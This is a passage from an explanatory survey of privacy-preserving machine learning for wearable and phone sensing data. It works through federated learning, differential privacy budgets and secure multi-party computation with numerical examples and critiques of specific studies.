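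Federated learning may also reduce accuracy. Kalpande and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Martis and McConville in which standard federated averaging performed about 10–15% worse than centralised training on phone data. In a January 2026 doctoral thesis, *Privacy-Preserving AI for Mental Wellbeing Monitoring*, Martis calls federated training competitive with centralised training under realistic conditions. Both descriptions can be fair, but a 10% loss matters for mood models because their accuracy is already low. It would reduce an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.59.

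### A university that monitors students' emotions

Gutiérrez, Villegas-Ch and Luján-Mora (2025), in *Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments*, tried a federated system on the phones, tablets and laptops of 150 students aged 18 to 25 at a university in Ecuador. The system analysed the students' faces through the camera, their voices through the microphone, and their writing on the learning platform Moodle. The devices adapted three models, already trained on public datasets, to the students, and a server then averaged the updates.

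Gutiérrez and colleagues say that students' privacy is "kept intact" because images and voice recordings stay on the device and the device encrypts its updates before sending them. Encryption stops someone who intercepts an update from reading it, but it doesn't protect students from the server, which has to decrypt the updates to average them. They report no test of whether the server could reconstruct data or infer traits from the updates.

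The claim that federated learning keeps data on the device is weakest for text. Students write their forum posts and assignments on Moodle, so the university already has them, and the paper describes software that extracts these texts from the Moodle database for analysis.

Federated learning also doesn't control what happens to the system's conclusions, so the label "anxious" can reach the university even if images of the student's face stay on the phone. Teachers have a dashboard of the class's emotions, which the paper describes as aggregated and anonymous. But a sample screen shows the emotion detected in a single student's forum post, such as anxiety, with a confidence score. If the teacher can also see the post, finding its author would not be hard. The researchers also plotted individual students' academic results by their predominant emotion, so they had each student's emotion estimates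 alongside their grades.

The system reached an F1 score of 86%, slightly below that of centralised models, and did worst on anxiety. Participation was 15% higher and grades were 12% higher in the semester with the system than in the semester before it. The study had no comparison group, so a different course or an easier exam could have had the same effect. Gutiérrez and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test whether the changes were statistically significant.

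### What goes wrong with sensor data

Federated averaging is designed for clients that all have the same inputs, which phones rarely do. Battery-saving software stops some sensors, people refuse permissions, and cheaper phones lack some hardware. In the Danish data, 30 of the 59 features were missing between 50% and 80% of the time. Kalpande and colleagues filled such gaps with estimates from similar records and discarded any feature missing at least 80% of the time. They also cite a review of 16 federated studies of mental health, none of which had designed a model for clients with different sensors.

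Labels are scarcer still. Almost everyone in DiversityOne reported a good mood most of the time. In China and Denmark, fewer than 100 ratings each were in the most negative category, so the researchers merged five categories into three. The problem is worse when each client is a phone. If someone reports no bad days in a month, their phone can learn only to predict good ones, and its update pushes the shared model in that direction. The server can't correct this by inspecting the labels, because they stay on the phone too. One remedy is to let clients first learn from unlabelled recordings, as in a study of physical activity that *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing* (2025) describes.

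The same behaviour can also mean different things in different people, as it did for the two phone owners in the first example. One common fix, FedProx, penalises local models that move far from the shared model. It made little difference in FedFAP, scoring 0.732 against 0.744 for plain averaging. Kalpande and colleagues conclude that personalisation mattered more than the method of averaging.

Clients do not drop out of training at random. The gaps in the Frankfurt patients' data suggested that a federated model trained on whichever phones are available may get the least data from people when they are most ill. Martis reports good results despite dropout, and *FedEmoNet* cites an emotion recognition system that reached 97.5% accuracy with 20% of clients missing. But such tests don't capture this problem if researchers remove clients at random. FedFAP assumed that all six countries took part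 in every round.

Training also uses battery power and network data. FedFAP's best result took 50 rounds of ten passes through the training data, or 500 passes in all. That is easy for a university computer but a burden for a phone that also has to record sensor data all day. The text model in the Ecuadorian system has 110 million weights, which take up about 440 megabytes at four bytes each, although the researchers trained only its last four layers. One activity recognition method in the human sensing survey reduces traffic by sending a condensed, typical example of each activity instead of the whole model, but the example may itself reveal something about the person.

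Finally, a client can send the server false information. In the example with two phones, if the second phone reports 2,700 records instead of 100, its share of the average rises from 25% to 90%, and the shared weight becomes −0.12 instead of 0.4. The Ecuadorian system prevents this by counting every device equally, but a device could still distort the average by sending an enormous update. The server can reject updates that look extreme, though it can't check whether a plausible update came from real data. Secure aggregation would also make extreme updates harder to detect.

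### What federated learning achieves

Despite these leaks, federated learning removes the easiest way to misuse sensor data. The incident that exposed more than 61 million fitness tracker records was possible because they were all stored in one place. If every tracker had been a client, a thief who broke into the server would have found a model and perhaps some recent updates. To get the recordings, the thief would have had to attack devices one by one, or take over the server and run an attack like the one above for many rounds. Even if each client were a whole hospital or country, breaching one would expose only that client's share of the data.

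Federated learning also limits what the company can do later. A company that stores raw recordings can decide five years later to estimate its users' risk of diabetes. If it has only a mood model and old updates, it would have to extract that information from numbers that may hardly contain it, or run new training on users' phones. An engineer who wants to look up a former partner's movements can't simply search a database. These protections depend on the company deleting updates after averaging them and not uploading the recordings for some other purpose, which users usually can't verify.

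Federated learning also lets groups in different countries train a model together without exchanging records. Laws, ethics committees and institutional rules may forbid sending health or location data abroad, and many groups have too few participants to train a good model alone. For example, only 19 of FedFAP's participants were from India. The updates that groups share may still be subject to data protection law, since an update that reveals a speaker's sex may well count as personal data. Kalpande and colleagues acknowledge that FedFAP gives no formal guarantee against leaks, and propose adding secure aggregation and differential privacy.

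Federated learning covers only training, so an app could still send readings to a server each time it needs an estimate. An app can avoid this by making the estimate on the phone, where Martis found that fine-tuned small language models can predict wellbeing accurately.

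## Differential privacy: what the guarantee covers and what it costs

Federated learning keeps recordings on the device, but it does not limit what an update or a finished model reveals. Differential privacy sets a limit that holds against every possible attack, including unknown ones, whereas experiments with filters and noisy recordings can only show that particular attacks fail. The drawback is that it requires adding random noise, and the amount depends heavily on whether the guarantee covers one minute of a person's data or everything they contributed.

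### The definition

Suppose researchers could run a study twice, once with Anna's data and once without. If their procedure is differentially private, any particular result is almost equally likely in both runs, so the result says little about whether Anna took part. In symbols, a randomised procedure *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one entry and any set *S* of possible results:

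Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

Here *ε* (epsilon) is the privacy budget. Take an attacker who thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna took part. If *δ* is zero, the budget limits how sure the attacker can become after seeing the result:

| Privacy budget | Largest ratio between the two probabilities | Highest certainty the attacker can reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52% |
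| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

These are upper bounds, and real attackers usually learn much less. A budget of 10 gives almost no mathematical guarantee against someone identifying Anna, but it doesn't mean that anyone will.

The other number, *δ* (delta), is roughly the probability that the limit fails. For example, a procedure that publishes each record in full with a probability of one in 1,000, and otherwise withholds it, satisfies the definition with a budget of zero and a delta of 0.001. With 496 records, it has a 39% chance of publishing at least one. Researchers therefore try to keep delta far below one divided by the number of records.

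The definition of differential privacy leaves open what counts as an entry, which can be a single reading, a minute of signal or a whole person. Much of the confusion about differential privacy in wearables comes from this choice.

### Noise on the phone or at the server

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is the Laplace mechanism, which adds noise to the answer from a Laplace distribution with scale *b* = Δ/*ε*. The sensitivity Δ is the most that changing one entry could change the answer. Changing one entry therefore shifts the distribution of the noisy answer by at most Δ, which changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most exp(Δ/*b*), or exp(*ε*).

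Say an app asks people to rate their stress from 0 to 10. One person's rating can change by up to 10, so a privacy budget of 1 requires noise of scale 10, which has a standard deviation of about 14. Someone who taps 7 might send the server 21 or −12. Nobody can tell much from that number, but the noise largely cancels out when many reports are averaged. The noise in the mean of 10,000 such reports has a standard deviation of about 0.14.

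If people trust the server with their true ratings, it can add the noise after calculating the mean. One person can change the mean of 10,000 ratings by at most 0.001, so the noise needs a standard deviation of only about 0.0014, a hundred times less for the same privacy budget. However, noise added there protects people only from those who see the published mean. The service, its insiders and a thief who breaks into the server can still see every true rating, whereas noise added on the phone protects people from them too.

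Hospitals face the same choice when they share features computed from brain recordings. *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization* (Sadiq and Toorani, 2026) compares three arrangements. Each hospital can add noise before sending its patients' features, a trusted server can add it after collecting them, or each hospital can train a model on its own noisy features and send only model updates. Because a patient may appear in the records of several hospitals, the system uses a secret key to give that patient the same code everywhere, so that the server can remove duplicates. The system must not release these codes with the noisy features, because someone could use them to link the patient's records again.

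Releasing a person's features requires much more noise than releasing one score, because the noise has to hide all the features together. The EmoPhone study computed 10,581 features for each prompt. If each ranged from 0 to 1, a privacy budget of 1 for the whole row would require Laplace noise of scale 10,581 on every feature, which would leave nothing useful. Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, grows only with the square root of the number of features, but it is still far too large here.

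Sadiq and Toorani calculated the Laplace noise needed for a patient's full set of features, but used other noise levels in their Laplace experiments. These experiments therefore show how the features respond to noise, but not how useful the features would be with a formal guarantee for each patient. The study also did not extensively test re-identification or other attacks.

### Training a model with noise

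Most sensing companies want a trained model rather than a table of noisy features. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. At each step, the algorithm takes a random batch of records and calculates a gradient for each one. It clips the gradients, which means shrinking any that exceed a maximum length *L*, adds them up, and adds Gaussian noise. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, writes the step like this, with slightly different symbols:

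*w*_new = *w*_old − *η* × (Σ clip(*gᵢ*, *L*) + noise)

Here *w* is the model's weights, *gᵢ* is the gradient for record *i*, and *η* sets the step size. The noise has standard deviation *σL*, and the researchers choose *σ*. Clipping prevents any record from changing the sum by more than a fixed amount, and the noise is large enough to hide a change of that size.

The heart-rate reading that a server recovered from a single gradient shows why clipping and noise both matter. The reading was a pulse of 72 and a movement level of 0.4, and its gradient was (36, 0.2, 0.5). Clipping the gradient to length 1 gives about (1.000, 0.0056, 0.0139). The server can still divide the first two numbers by the third to get (72, 0.4), because clipping shrinks all three by the same factor. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1, for example (0.3, −0.8, 1.1), means the server receives (1.30, −0.79, 1.11)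 instead. The same division then gives (1.17, −0.71), which is meaningless.

Adding thousands of readings to a batch increases the sum of the clipped gradients but not the noise. Private training therefore works much better on large datasets than on the small ones common in emotion research.

Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2024), in *Differential privacy enables fair and accurate AI-based analysis of speech disorders*, tried to reconstruct a man's speech from the updates of two models. They recovered a partly intelligible recording from the ordinary model and nothing recognisable from the one trained with differential privacy. This demonstration used a single recording, so it doesn't measure how well differential privacy protects speech in general.

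### What happens over a year

Each result that draws on a person's data uses some of their privacy budget. Under basic composition, which adds up the budgets of all the results, an app that publishes a daily statistic at a budget of 0.1 uses 36.5 in a year.

This is pessimistic, because the noise on some days will mislead an attacker and offset what they learn on others. Advanced composition takes this into account in exchange for a small extra delta, *δ′*. For *k* releases, the total budget is:

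*ε*_total = *ε* √(2*k* ln(1/*δ′*)) + *kε*(exp(*ε*) − 1)

With 365 releases at an epsilon of 0.1 each and an extra delta of one in a million, the total epsilon is about 13.9. That is much lower than 36.5, but it still allows a result to be about a million times more likely with a person's data than without it.

The app could instead fix the total at 1 for the year, which gives each day a budget of about 0.0096 under advanced composition. If phones add the noise to stress ratings from 0 to 10, the daily mean over 10,000 people has an error of about 15 points, which is larger than the scale. If a trusted server adds it, the error is about 0.15 points. A service can therefore publish a useful daily average for a year with a strong guarantee for each person, if it has many users who trust it with their ratings.

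Better methods can reduce this error. *Matrix Factorization for Practical Continual Mean Estimation Under User-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) develops one for means that a service publishes repeatedly, with a guarantee that covers everything a person contributed. Matrix factorisation coordinates the noise across releases so that it partly cancels out.

Another problem with wearable data is that the app's output can affect what it records next. Someone who receives a stress alert may go for a walk, which changes the next hour of data. *Differentially Private Continual Release with Relative Error* (2026) uses a version of differential privacy that covers such feedback by requiring the guarantee to hold even if an adversary chooses each new data point after seeing all the earlier results.

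A fixed privacy budget eventually runs out if every release uses the same share of it. *PLDP-IDS* (2026) explains that, for endless streams from phones and wearables, protecting each report separately fails to hide patterns that last for several reports, but protecting the whole stream uses up the budget.

It compromises by protecting any run of reports up to a chosen length. With a window of seven daily reports, the budget covers any one week. Two weeks spent at home during a depressive episode would span two such windows and could use twice the budget. *PLDP-IDS* lets users choose their own window and budget, but notes that people with more sensitive data tend to choose stronger protection, which makes their reports noisier. A server that relied mainly on the least noisy reports would then give these people's data the least weight.

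### Stress detection on WESAD

In *Generating Synthetic Health Sensor Data for Privacy-Preserving Wearable Stress Detection*, Lange, Wenzlitschke and Rahm (2024) tested private training on wristband data from WESAD, a set of laboratory recordings of 15 people. They classified the data as stressed or not stressed.

Their method produces artificial recordings instead of adding noise to the stress detector. A generator creates the recordings, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. Only the discriminator uses the real recordings, so only its training needs added noise. Any calculation on a differentially private result is also private if it doesn't use the original data again. Researchers can therefore train any number of stress detectors on the artificial recordings without using more of the privacy budget.

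Lange and colleagues left each person out in turn, trained everything on the other 14, and tested the detector on the one left out. The table compares their best F1 scores with those of an earlier private model.

| Privacy budget | Earlier model | Best model using artificial data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No privacy | 91.6 | 93.0 |
| 10 | 76.1 | 88.0 |
| 1 | 71.3 | 85.4 |
| 0.1 | 68.7 | 84.2 |

This was a large improvement at the time, but the scores in the last column are the best of several set-ups. At a budget of 0.1, detectors trained only on artificial data scored between 76.3 and 84.2, depending on the type of network and the amount of artificial data, so the choice of detector mattered about as much as the privacy budget.

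The scores also look better than they are because a useless detector would not score zero. When Lange and colleagues trained detectors directly on the real recordings with a budget of 0.1, one type of network scored 71.7 and another scored 28.3. These add up to 100, as they would if the first network always output "not stressed" and the other always output "stressed". This assumes that the F1 score behaves like accuracy, which seems likely because the two are almost identical for the best private models. A score of about 72 would then require no ability to detect stress, and 84.2 would be a little over halfway from there to 93.0.

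### A minute or a person

The privacy budget of 0.1 that Lange and colleagues describe as a very strict guarantee is strict only for one minute of data. They set the noise for a dataset of at most 496 one-minute windows, so the guarantee hides whether any one of those windows was in the training data. The windows came from 14 people, about 35 each, and an attacker who wants to know whether a particular person took part can look for traces of all of that person's windows.

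The paper gives no person-level figure, but its settings are enough to calculate one. To get from a dataset with Anna's windows to one without them, change one window at a time and apply the definition at each step. After *k* steps:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*kε*) × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ* × (1 + exp(*ε*) + … + exp((*k* − 1)*ε*))

With 35 windows and a record-level delta of 0.001, the results are:

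| Budget for one window | Budget for one person | Delta for one person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 35 | Above 1 |
| 10 | 350 | Above 1 |

A delta of 0.31 would permit a procedure that published everything about Anna almost one time in three. A delta above 1 permits anything, so this bound gives her no protection in the other two rows. The 0.31 in the first row comes from adding up the series exactly. *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* (2021) uses a common shortcut that replaces every term in the series with the largest one, which raises delta to 1.05 even at the strictest setting.

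This doesn't mean that the stress detectors leak Anna's data. The bound must hold for any differentially private procedure, so an analysis of the specific training method may give a tighter one. Ganesh provides such an analysis for DP-SGD. In a standard image-recognition set-up, the budget for a group of records grew almost in proportion to the group's size, with no increase in delta, while the general bound grew exponentially.

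Even in this analysis, Ganesh treats the record-level budget multiplied by the group size as a lower limit on the group's true budget at the same delta. If the noise was only just sufficient for the record-level guarantee, the person-level budgets would be at least 3.5, 35 and 350. A budget of 3.5 could still be useful, but one of 35 would guarantee practically nothing. *ULDP-FL* (2023) also found that the budget grew rapidly when it converted guarantees for single records into guarantees for groups of up to 64.

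The gap would be far wider in daily life, because a watch worn for 16 hours a day produces 960 one-minute windows daily. A record-level guarantee can hide a single minute, such as a brief panic attack, but it is not designed to hide a pattern across many records, such as a month of insomnia.

The alternative is to set the noise to protect whole people from the start, by limiting how much each person can contribute to the model in total. This is difficult with 14 people. Publishing only their average stress on a scale from 0 to 10, with a person-level privacy budget of 1, would require noise with a standard deviation of about one point. Training a neural network is harder still, because thousands of weights must be learned from the same 14 people. A company with millions of users could provide the same guarantee with much less noise.

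### Noise that protects less than its name suggests

Later work on WESAD combined differential privacy with federated learning. In *Balancing Between Privacy and Utility for Affect Recognition Using Multitask Learning*, Benouis, Andre and Can (2024) trained one network to recognise both stress and the wearer's identity, then added noise mainly to the layers used for identification. With a privacy budget of 15, the network recognised stress with 90% accuracy, and its accuracy in identifying people fell from 92% to 47%.

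The 90% cannot be compared with the scores from the artificial recordings, because the people in the test data were also in the training data. Oliver and Dakshit (2025) measured this effect on WESAD in *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection*. Their model used chest sensors to distinguish three states, and it was right 55–83% of the time for new people and more than 99.7% of the time for people in its training data. WESAD has only one session per person, so part of that gap may come from the model recognising the session.

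The 47% is also less reassuring than it sounds, because guessing among 15 people would be right 7% of the time. On a second dataset, with 55 people, identification accuracy was 38%, compared with 2% for guessing. More importantly, these figures are for an identity recogniser that the researchers had damaged with noise. An attacker could train a new one on the layers that both tasks share. If those layers receive no noise, differential privacy gives no guarantee about what they reveal.

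The speech-emotion experiments by Feng, Peri and Narayanan come closer to protecting whole people, because each client adds noise to its entire update. The table shows the results for one of the two sets of speech features, from the dataset in which each of the 91 speakers was a single client. The scores are balanced accuracies, and guessing gives 25% for emotion and 50% for sex. The attacker saw one update from each client.

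| Privacy budget | Emotion recognised | Speaker's sex inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 66.3% | 80.1% |
| 50 | 64.1% | 69.3% |
| 25 | 64.5% | 58.6% |
| 10 | 63.0% | 52.2% |
| 5 | 61.6% | 50.1% |

Letting the attacker see more updates made the attack effective again at a privacy budget of 50, but helped little at budgets of 10 or 5. On another dataset, emotion recognition performance fell by up to nine points at a budget of 5.

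The formal guarantee covers one recording, although Feng and colleagues call it user-level privacy. Their formula sets the noise according to how much one recording can change a client's update, and divides that amount by the number of recordings the client has. The speakers in the table had about 42 training recordings each, so hiding a whole speaker at the same privacy budget would take about 42 times as much noise. Lowering delta from one half to one in 100,000 would increase the noise by a further factor of about four. In the other two collections, the researchers split each speaker's recordings among ten clients, so even a guarantee for a whole client would cover only a tenth of a person's speech.

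The noise still stopped the attack. A system can have a weak formal guarantee and still protect well against a particular attacker, and it is reasonable to value both the guarantee and the protection. But a company that cites a privacy budget as proof should also say what the budget covers.

### Who loses accuracy

Clipping and noise make it hardest for a model to learn patterns that only a few people show. If 1,000 people contribute similar gradients, their sum stands out from the noise, but the sum from 30 unusual people may not. Clipping can also shrink the large gradients from people for whom the model still makes wrong predictions.

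Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured this with recordings from 2,839 German speakers, some of whom had speech disorders or a cleft lip and palate. With a budget of 7.5, overall accuracy fell from 99.1% to 95.3%. The team describes any budget below 10 as strong privacy, though other researchers reserve that term for budgets of 1 or less. The study's delta of 0.001 is also rather large for 1,979 training speakers, at about twice 1/1,979.

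The loss in accuracy was uneven across groups. It was about four percentage points for children with a cleft (from 99.8% to 96.1%) and about ten for people with a cleft aged 15 to 29 (from 97.8% to 87.4%). The training data included 290 children with a cleft but only 37 people in the older group, which is consistent with small groups losing more accuracy. The test data included only 21 people from the older group, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

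Stronger privacy also widened the gap in accuracy between women and men. Without privacy, the model was about equally accurate at detecting dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech, in both sexes. At a privacy budget of 0.87, its accuracy was 89% for women and 83% for men. Among healthy speakers, it was more accurate for men. At budgets between 2 and 10, the differences between the sexes were small.

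In a small study, differential privacy can lower accuracy for everyone. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used it to train a model to detect Parkinson's disease from the speech of 100 Colombians, accuracy fell from 82% to 69% at a privacy budget of 7.4. When they started from a model already trained on 360 hours of public recordings of healthy English speakers, accuracy was 79% at a stricter budget of 4.4. Training on public data does not use any of the participants' privacy budget, so this is one of the most practical remedies for small clinical studies, if suitable public recordings exist.

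WESAD shows how much the performance loss from differential privacy can vary between individuals. At a privacy budget of 1, the best private model averaged 85.4, with scores of 100 for three of the 15 people and 43 for another, meaning it was wrong more than half the time for that person. The best ordinary model had scored 89 for the same person, and at the stricter budget of 0.1 the private score was 83. More noise can't have made the data more informative, so with so few people much of this variation is probably luck.

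### Hiding participation and preventing inference

All these guarantees are defined by comparing what happens when a person's data is used with what happens when it isn't. They don't prevent anyone from learning facts that would have come out either way. Suppose a study finds that people who stop leaving home and sleep irregularly are often depressed. An insurer can apply this finding to Anna whether or not she took part, even if the study's privacy guarantee was perfect.

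The experiments above demonstrate this limit, although they were not designed to. The private speech model was 95% accurate on 860 speakers whose data was not used to train it. The private stress detectors also worked on people left out of training. The more accurate such models are on new people, the more useful they are, and the more an employer could infer about a new member of staff. Private training may even make these inferences more common, because people and institutions that trust the guarantee may contribute more data.

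*NeuroPriv* (2026) addresses inference directly by training a network to change the data from a wearable EEG device so that it remains useful for one task but reveals less about the wearer. Balanced accuracy fell only from 0.788 to 0.781 on the intended task, but it fell from 0.858 to 0.563 for inferring gender, from 0.789 to 0.467 for age, and from 0.692 to 0.206 for identity. Identity inference was still about seven times as accurate as guessing.

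NeuroPriv offers a different kind of protection from differential privacy. It hides chosen traits of the wearer, but only from attacks like those in the test. It gives no guarantee against a stronger attacker or for traits that nobody tested, such as a diagnosis. In a separate comparison, plain Gaussian noise, a simpler alternative, weakened some inferences, but the attack on age did slightly better than before. Noise can't add information about someone's age, so that result probably reflects chance or the way the attack was trained.

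A result meant to describe one person can't also hide that person's data. If an app adds enough noise to hide Anna's data, "stressed" is almost as likely to appear when she is calm as when she is stressed, so she learns almost nothing from it.

Under the definition, a yes-or-no answer with a delta of zero can't have a balanced accuracy above exp(*ε*)/(1 + exp(*ε*)), even if the model behind it is perfect. With a privacy budget (*ε*) of 1, the limit is 73%. An answer that is right 95% of the time needs a budget of about 2.9, and a year of such daily answers adds up to about 1,075 under basic composition. Noise can protect Anna in a statistic about thousands of people, but the app has to protect her own stress reading by controlling who sees it, for example by calculating it on her phone and keeping it there.

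## Secure multi-party computation: what it hides and what it costs

A trusted server can publish the average of 10,000 stress ratings with a hundred times less noise than if each phone disguised its own rating, but the server receives every true rating. Secure multi-party computation avoids this trade-off by letting servers add up ratings that none of them can read. It can also apply a company's model to a person's signal without showing the signal to the company or the model to the person. Addition takes little computation, but running a model this way takes at least a hundred times as long as running it unprotected. That delay may be acceptable if a watch needs a prediction only every few minutes.

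### Adding up scores that no server can read

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla rate their stress as 7, 3 and 5, and want to know the total without revealing their own scores. Each phone splits its score into three numbers, called shares, and sends one to each of three servers. All sums keep only the last two digits, so 107 counts as 7.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum, last two digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
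| Anna's shares | 61 | 18 | 28 | 7 |
| Ben's shares | 45 | 90 | 68 | 3 |
| Carla's shares | 12 | 77 | 16 | 5 |
| Server's total | 18 | 85 | 12 | 15 |

Anna's phone picks the first two shares at random and calculates the third. To any one server, her share is a random number. If servers 1 and 2 combine their shares, they get 79, which is compatible with any score. A third share of 28 would make the score 7, while 24 would make it 3. More computing power wouldn't help them, because the two shares contain no information about her score. The three servers then publish their totals, which add up to 115, and dropping the first digit gives 15.

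Servers can also multiply shares by a publicly known number, again without exchanging messages, which lets them compute averages and weighted sums. If each phone also shares the square of its score, the servers can work out how much the scores vary. Many statistics about a large group of users need little more than these operations.

### Why multiplying is harder and comparing is harder still

A model has to multiply a person's reading by a weight, and both may be secret. Servers can't simply multiply their own shares, because the product also depends on combinations of shares that different servers hold. The usual solution is a multiplication triple, which consists of two random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*. The servers prepare shares of all three in advance. To multiply a secret reading *x* by a secret weight *y*, they publish only the differences *d* = *x* − *a* and *e* =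 *y* − *b*, and then use the identity:

*xy* = *c* + *db* + *ea* + *de*

Since everyone knows *d* and *e*, each server can calculate its share of the right-hand side by itself. Suppose *x* = 7 and *y* = 3, with *a* = 52 and *b* = 88. The last two digits of 52 × 88 are 76, so *c* = 76. The servers publish *d* = 55 and *e* = 15, which look random because *a* and *b* are random. The formula gives 76 + 55 × 88 + 15 × 52 + 55 × 15 = 6,521, and its last two digits are 21, which is 7 × 3.

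Every multiplication needs a new triple. If the servers masked two readings with the same *a*, anyone could subtract the published numbers and get the difference between the readings. But triples don't depend on anyone's data, so the servers can prepare them while idle.

Most neural networks also contain layers that replace negative numbers with zero. This is easy on ordinary data, but a server can't tell from its share whether the hidden number is negative. In the example above, −5 becomes 95, and its shares might be 61 and 34 or 20 and 75. To find the sign, the servers have to convert their shares into shares of individual binary digits and work out the carries, each of which depends on the one before. They exchange messages at every step.

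*GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a model that needed 12,624 comparisons per prediction. With the digit-by-digit method, these took 1,549 rounds of messages, and each server sent 13.2 megabytes. If the servers were in two different cities and each round took 20 milliseconds, they would spend 31 seconds waiting. A newer technique called function secret sharing, which gives the servers split keys for the comparison itself, cut this to 37 rounds and about 0.5 megabytes. The waiting time would be less than a second.

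### Secure aggregation on phones that drop out

Secret sharing needs several servers that don't collude, whereas a company that runs federated learning usually has one. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, solved this by having the phones hide their updates from the server with masks that cancel out. Every pair of phones agrees on a random mask. One phone adds it to its update and the other subtracts it:

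*yᵤ* = *xᵤ* + Σ *sᵤ,ᵥ* (for *v* > *u*) − Σ *sᵥ,ᵤ* (for *v* < *u*)

Here *xᵤ* is the update from phone *u*, *sᵤ,ᵥ* is the mask it shares with phone *v*, and *yᵤ* is what it sends. Suppose Anna and Ben agree on 34, Anna and Carla on 81, and Ben and Carla on 59. With the same scores as before, and keeping two digits:

- Anna sends 7 + 34 + 81, which gives 22.
- Ben sends 3 − 34 + 59, which gives 28.
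- Carla sends 5 − 81 − 59, which gives 65.

The server adds 22, 28 and 65 modulo 100 and gets 15. A real update may contain a million numbers, but each pair of phones only needs to agree on a short secret, from which both generate the same long mask.

If Carla's phone loses its connection before sending anything, the server gets 22 + 28 = 50 instead of 10, because nothing cancels the masks that Anna and Ben share with Carla. Each phone therefore splits its secret key into shares beforehand and gives them to other phones. A set number of these shares can rebuild the key, but fewer reveal nothing about it. The remaining phones send their shares of Carla's key to the server, which recalculates the masks 81 and 59 and removes them.

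This creates a new danger if Carla's phone was only slow. When its 65 arrives, the server already knows both masks and can work out that Carla's score is 5. To prevent this, Bonawitz and colleagues gave each phone a second mask of its own, which it also splits into shares. The server may request the second masks of phones that finished or the keys of phones that dropped out, but never both for the same phone. A dishonest server could try to get both by telling Anna's phone that Carla's had dropped out and telling Ben's that it hadn't. In the stronger version of the protocol, the phones therefore sign the list of those that finished and check one another's signatures.

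With 1,024 phones and about a million 16-bit numbers per update, adding masks made the data sent only 1.73 times that of an unprotected update, or about 3.6 megabytes instead of 2.1. However, each phone's work grows in proportion to the number of participants. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* made this work grow far more slowly by pairing each phone with only a few others.

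Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026), in *DisAgg*, dropped the masks. Each phone splits its update into shares for a small committee of other phones, which add up the shares and return only the totals. With 100,000 phones and 100,000 numbers per update, the method was 4.6 times as fast as the best earlier one in which each phone sends only one message per training round. But the server chooses the committee, and the privacy proof assumes that the server follows the rules. A dishonest server could try to fill the committee with phones it controls.

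### Training a model together

The study closest to the data in question is *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026). It simulated groups of hospitals that jointly train a small network to tell normal from abnormal EEG recordings. The table shows the total time spent on aggregation over 100 rounds of training.

| Method | 10 hospitals | 40 hospitals | 70 hospitals |
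| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 0.2 s | 0.5 s | 0.9 s |
| 2017 protocol | 11 s | 179 s | 814 s |
| Each hospital paired with 5 to 11 others | 9 s | 25 s | 49 s |

Even 814 seconds is only about eight seconds per round, which a hospital could easily tolerate. With the neighbour method, each hospital's traffic was roughly a quarter of a megabyte per round, hardly more than the update itself. A version that lets hospitals check the server's sum about doubled the traffic. No hospital dropped out in the experiment, so these times don't show how much time recovery would add. Masks that cancel exactly shouldn't affect accuracy, but Rajabi and Toorani can't confirm this because they lost the accuracy figures for unprotected training.

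In secure aggregation, the server still sees a readable model after every round. Training entirely on shares avoids this, because nobody sees the model until the end. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026) trained a model this way with three servers and medical data on cells. Twenty passes through the data took about 20 minutes on a fast network and 45 minutes on one with a fifth of the capacity. The institutions that own the data can go offline after sending their shares, which would suit phones well.

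Phone-sensing researchers have also tried joint training under encryption. In *HCFContext*, Sadhu, Zonouz et al. (2019) designed a model that predicts a person's situation partly from what the phones of that person's colleagues record, such as Wi-Fi networks and battery levels. They tested it on only two months of data from five graduate students.

### Private inference, from text messages to speech

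In private inference, a trained model makes a prediction about a person without the model's owner seeing that person's data. Reich, Todoki and colleagues (2019) applied it to text messages in *Privacy-Preserving Classification of Personal Text Messages with Secure Multi-Party Computation*. They noted that such models can be used to infer depression, but they tested their method on detecting hate speech. It took seconds per message, whereas an earlier system based on encryption had taken 19 minutes and revealed some of the words.

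In *Private Speech Classification with Secure Multiparty Computation*, Bittner, De Cock and Dowsley (2020) then did the same for emotion in speech. A speaker, Alice, has a recording of about 3.5 seconds, and a company, Bob, has a neural network that sorts speech into eight emotions. Alice's device condenses the recording into 40 numbers and splits them into shares, and Bob splits the network's 93,064 weights into shares too. Bittner and colleagues simplified the network by averaging neighbouring values, because picking the largest would have required comparisons.

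In the first arrangement tested, Alice and Bob do all the computation themselves and neither trusts the other. In the second, they send their shares to three outside servers, at most one of which may be corrupt. The table gives the time to process one recording on two types of machine, with 32 and 96 processor cores.

| Who computes | What a corrupt party might do | 32 cores | 96 cores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
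| Alice and Bob | Only snoop | 40.5 s | 4.2 s |
| Alice and Bob | Break the rules | 316 s | 32 s |
| Three servers | Only snoop | 2.1 s | 0.26 s |
| Three servers | Break the rules | 12.4 s | 1.6 s |

Accuracy was 70.3%, the same as for the simplified network without protection. A faster rounding method lowered it to 64.4%.

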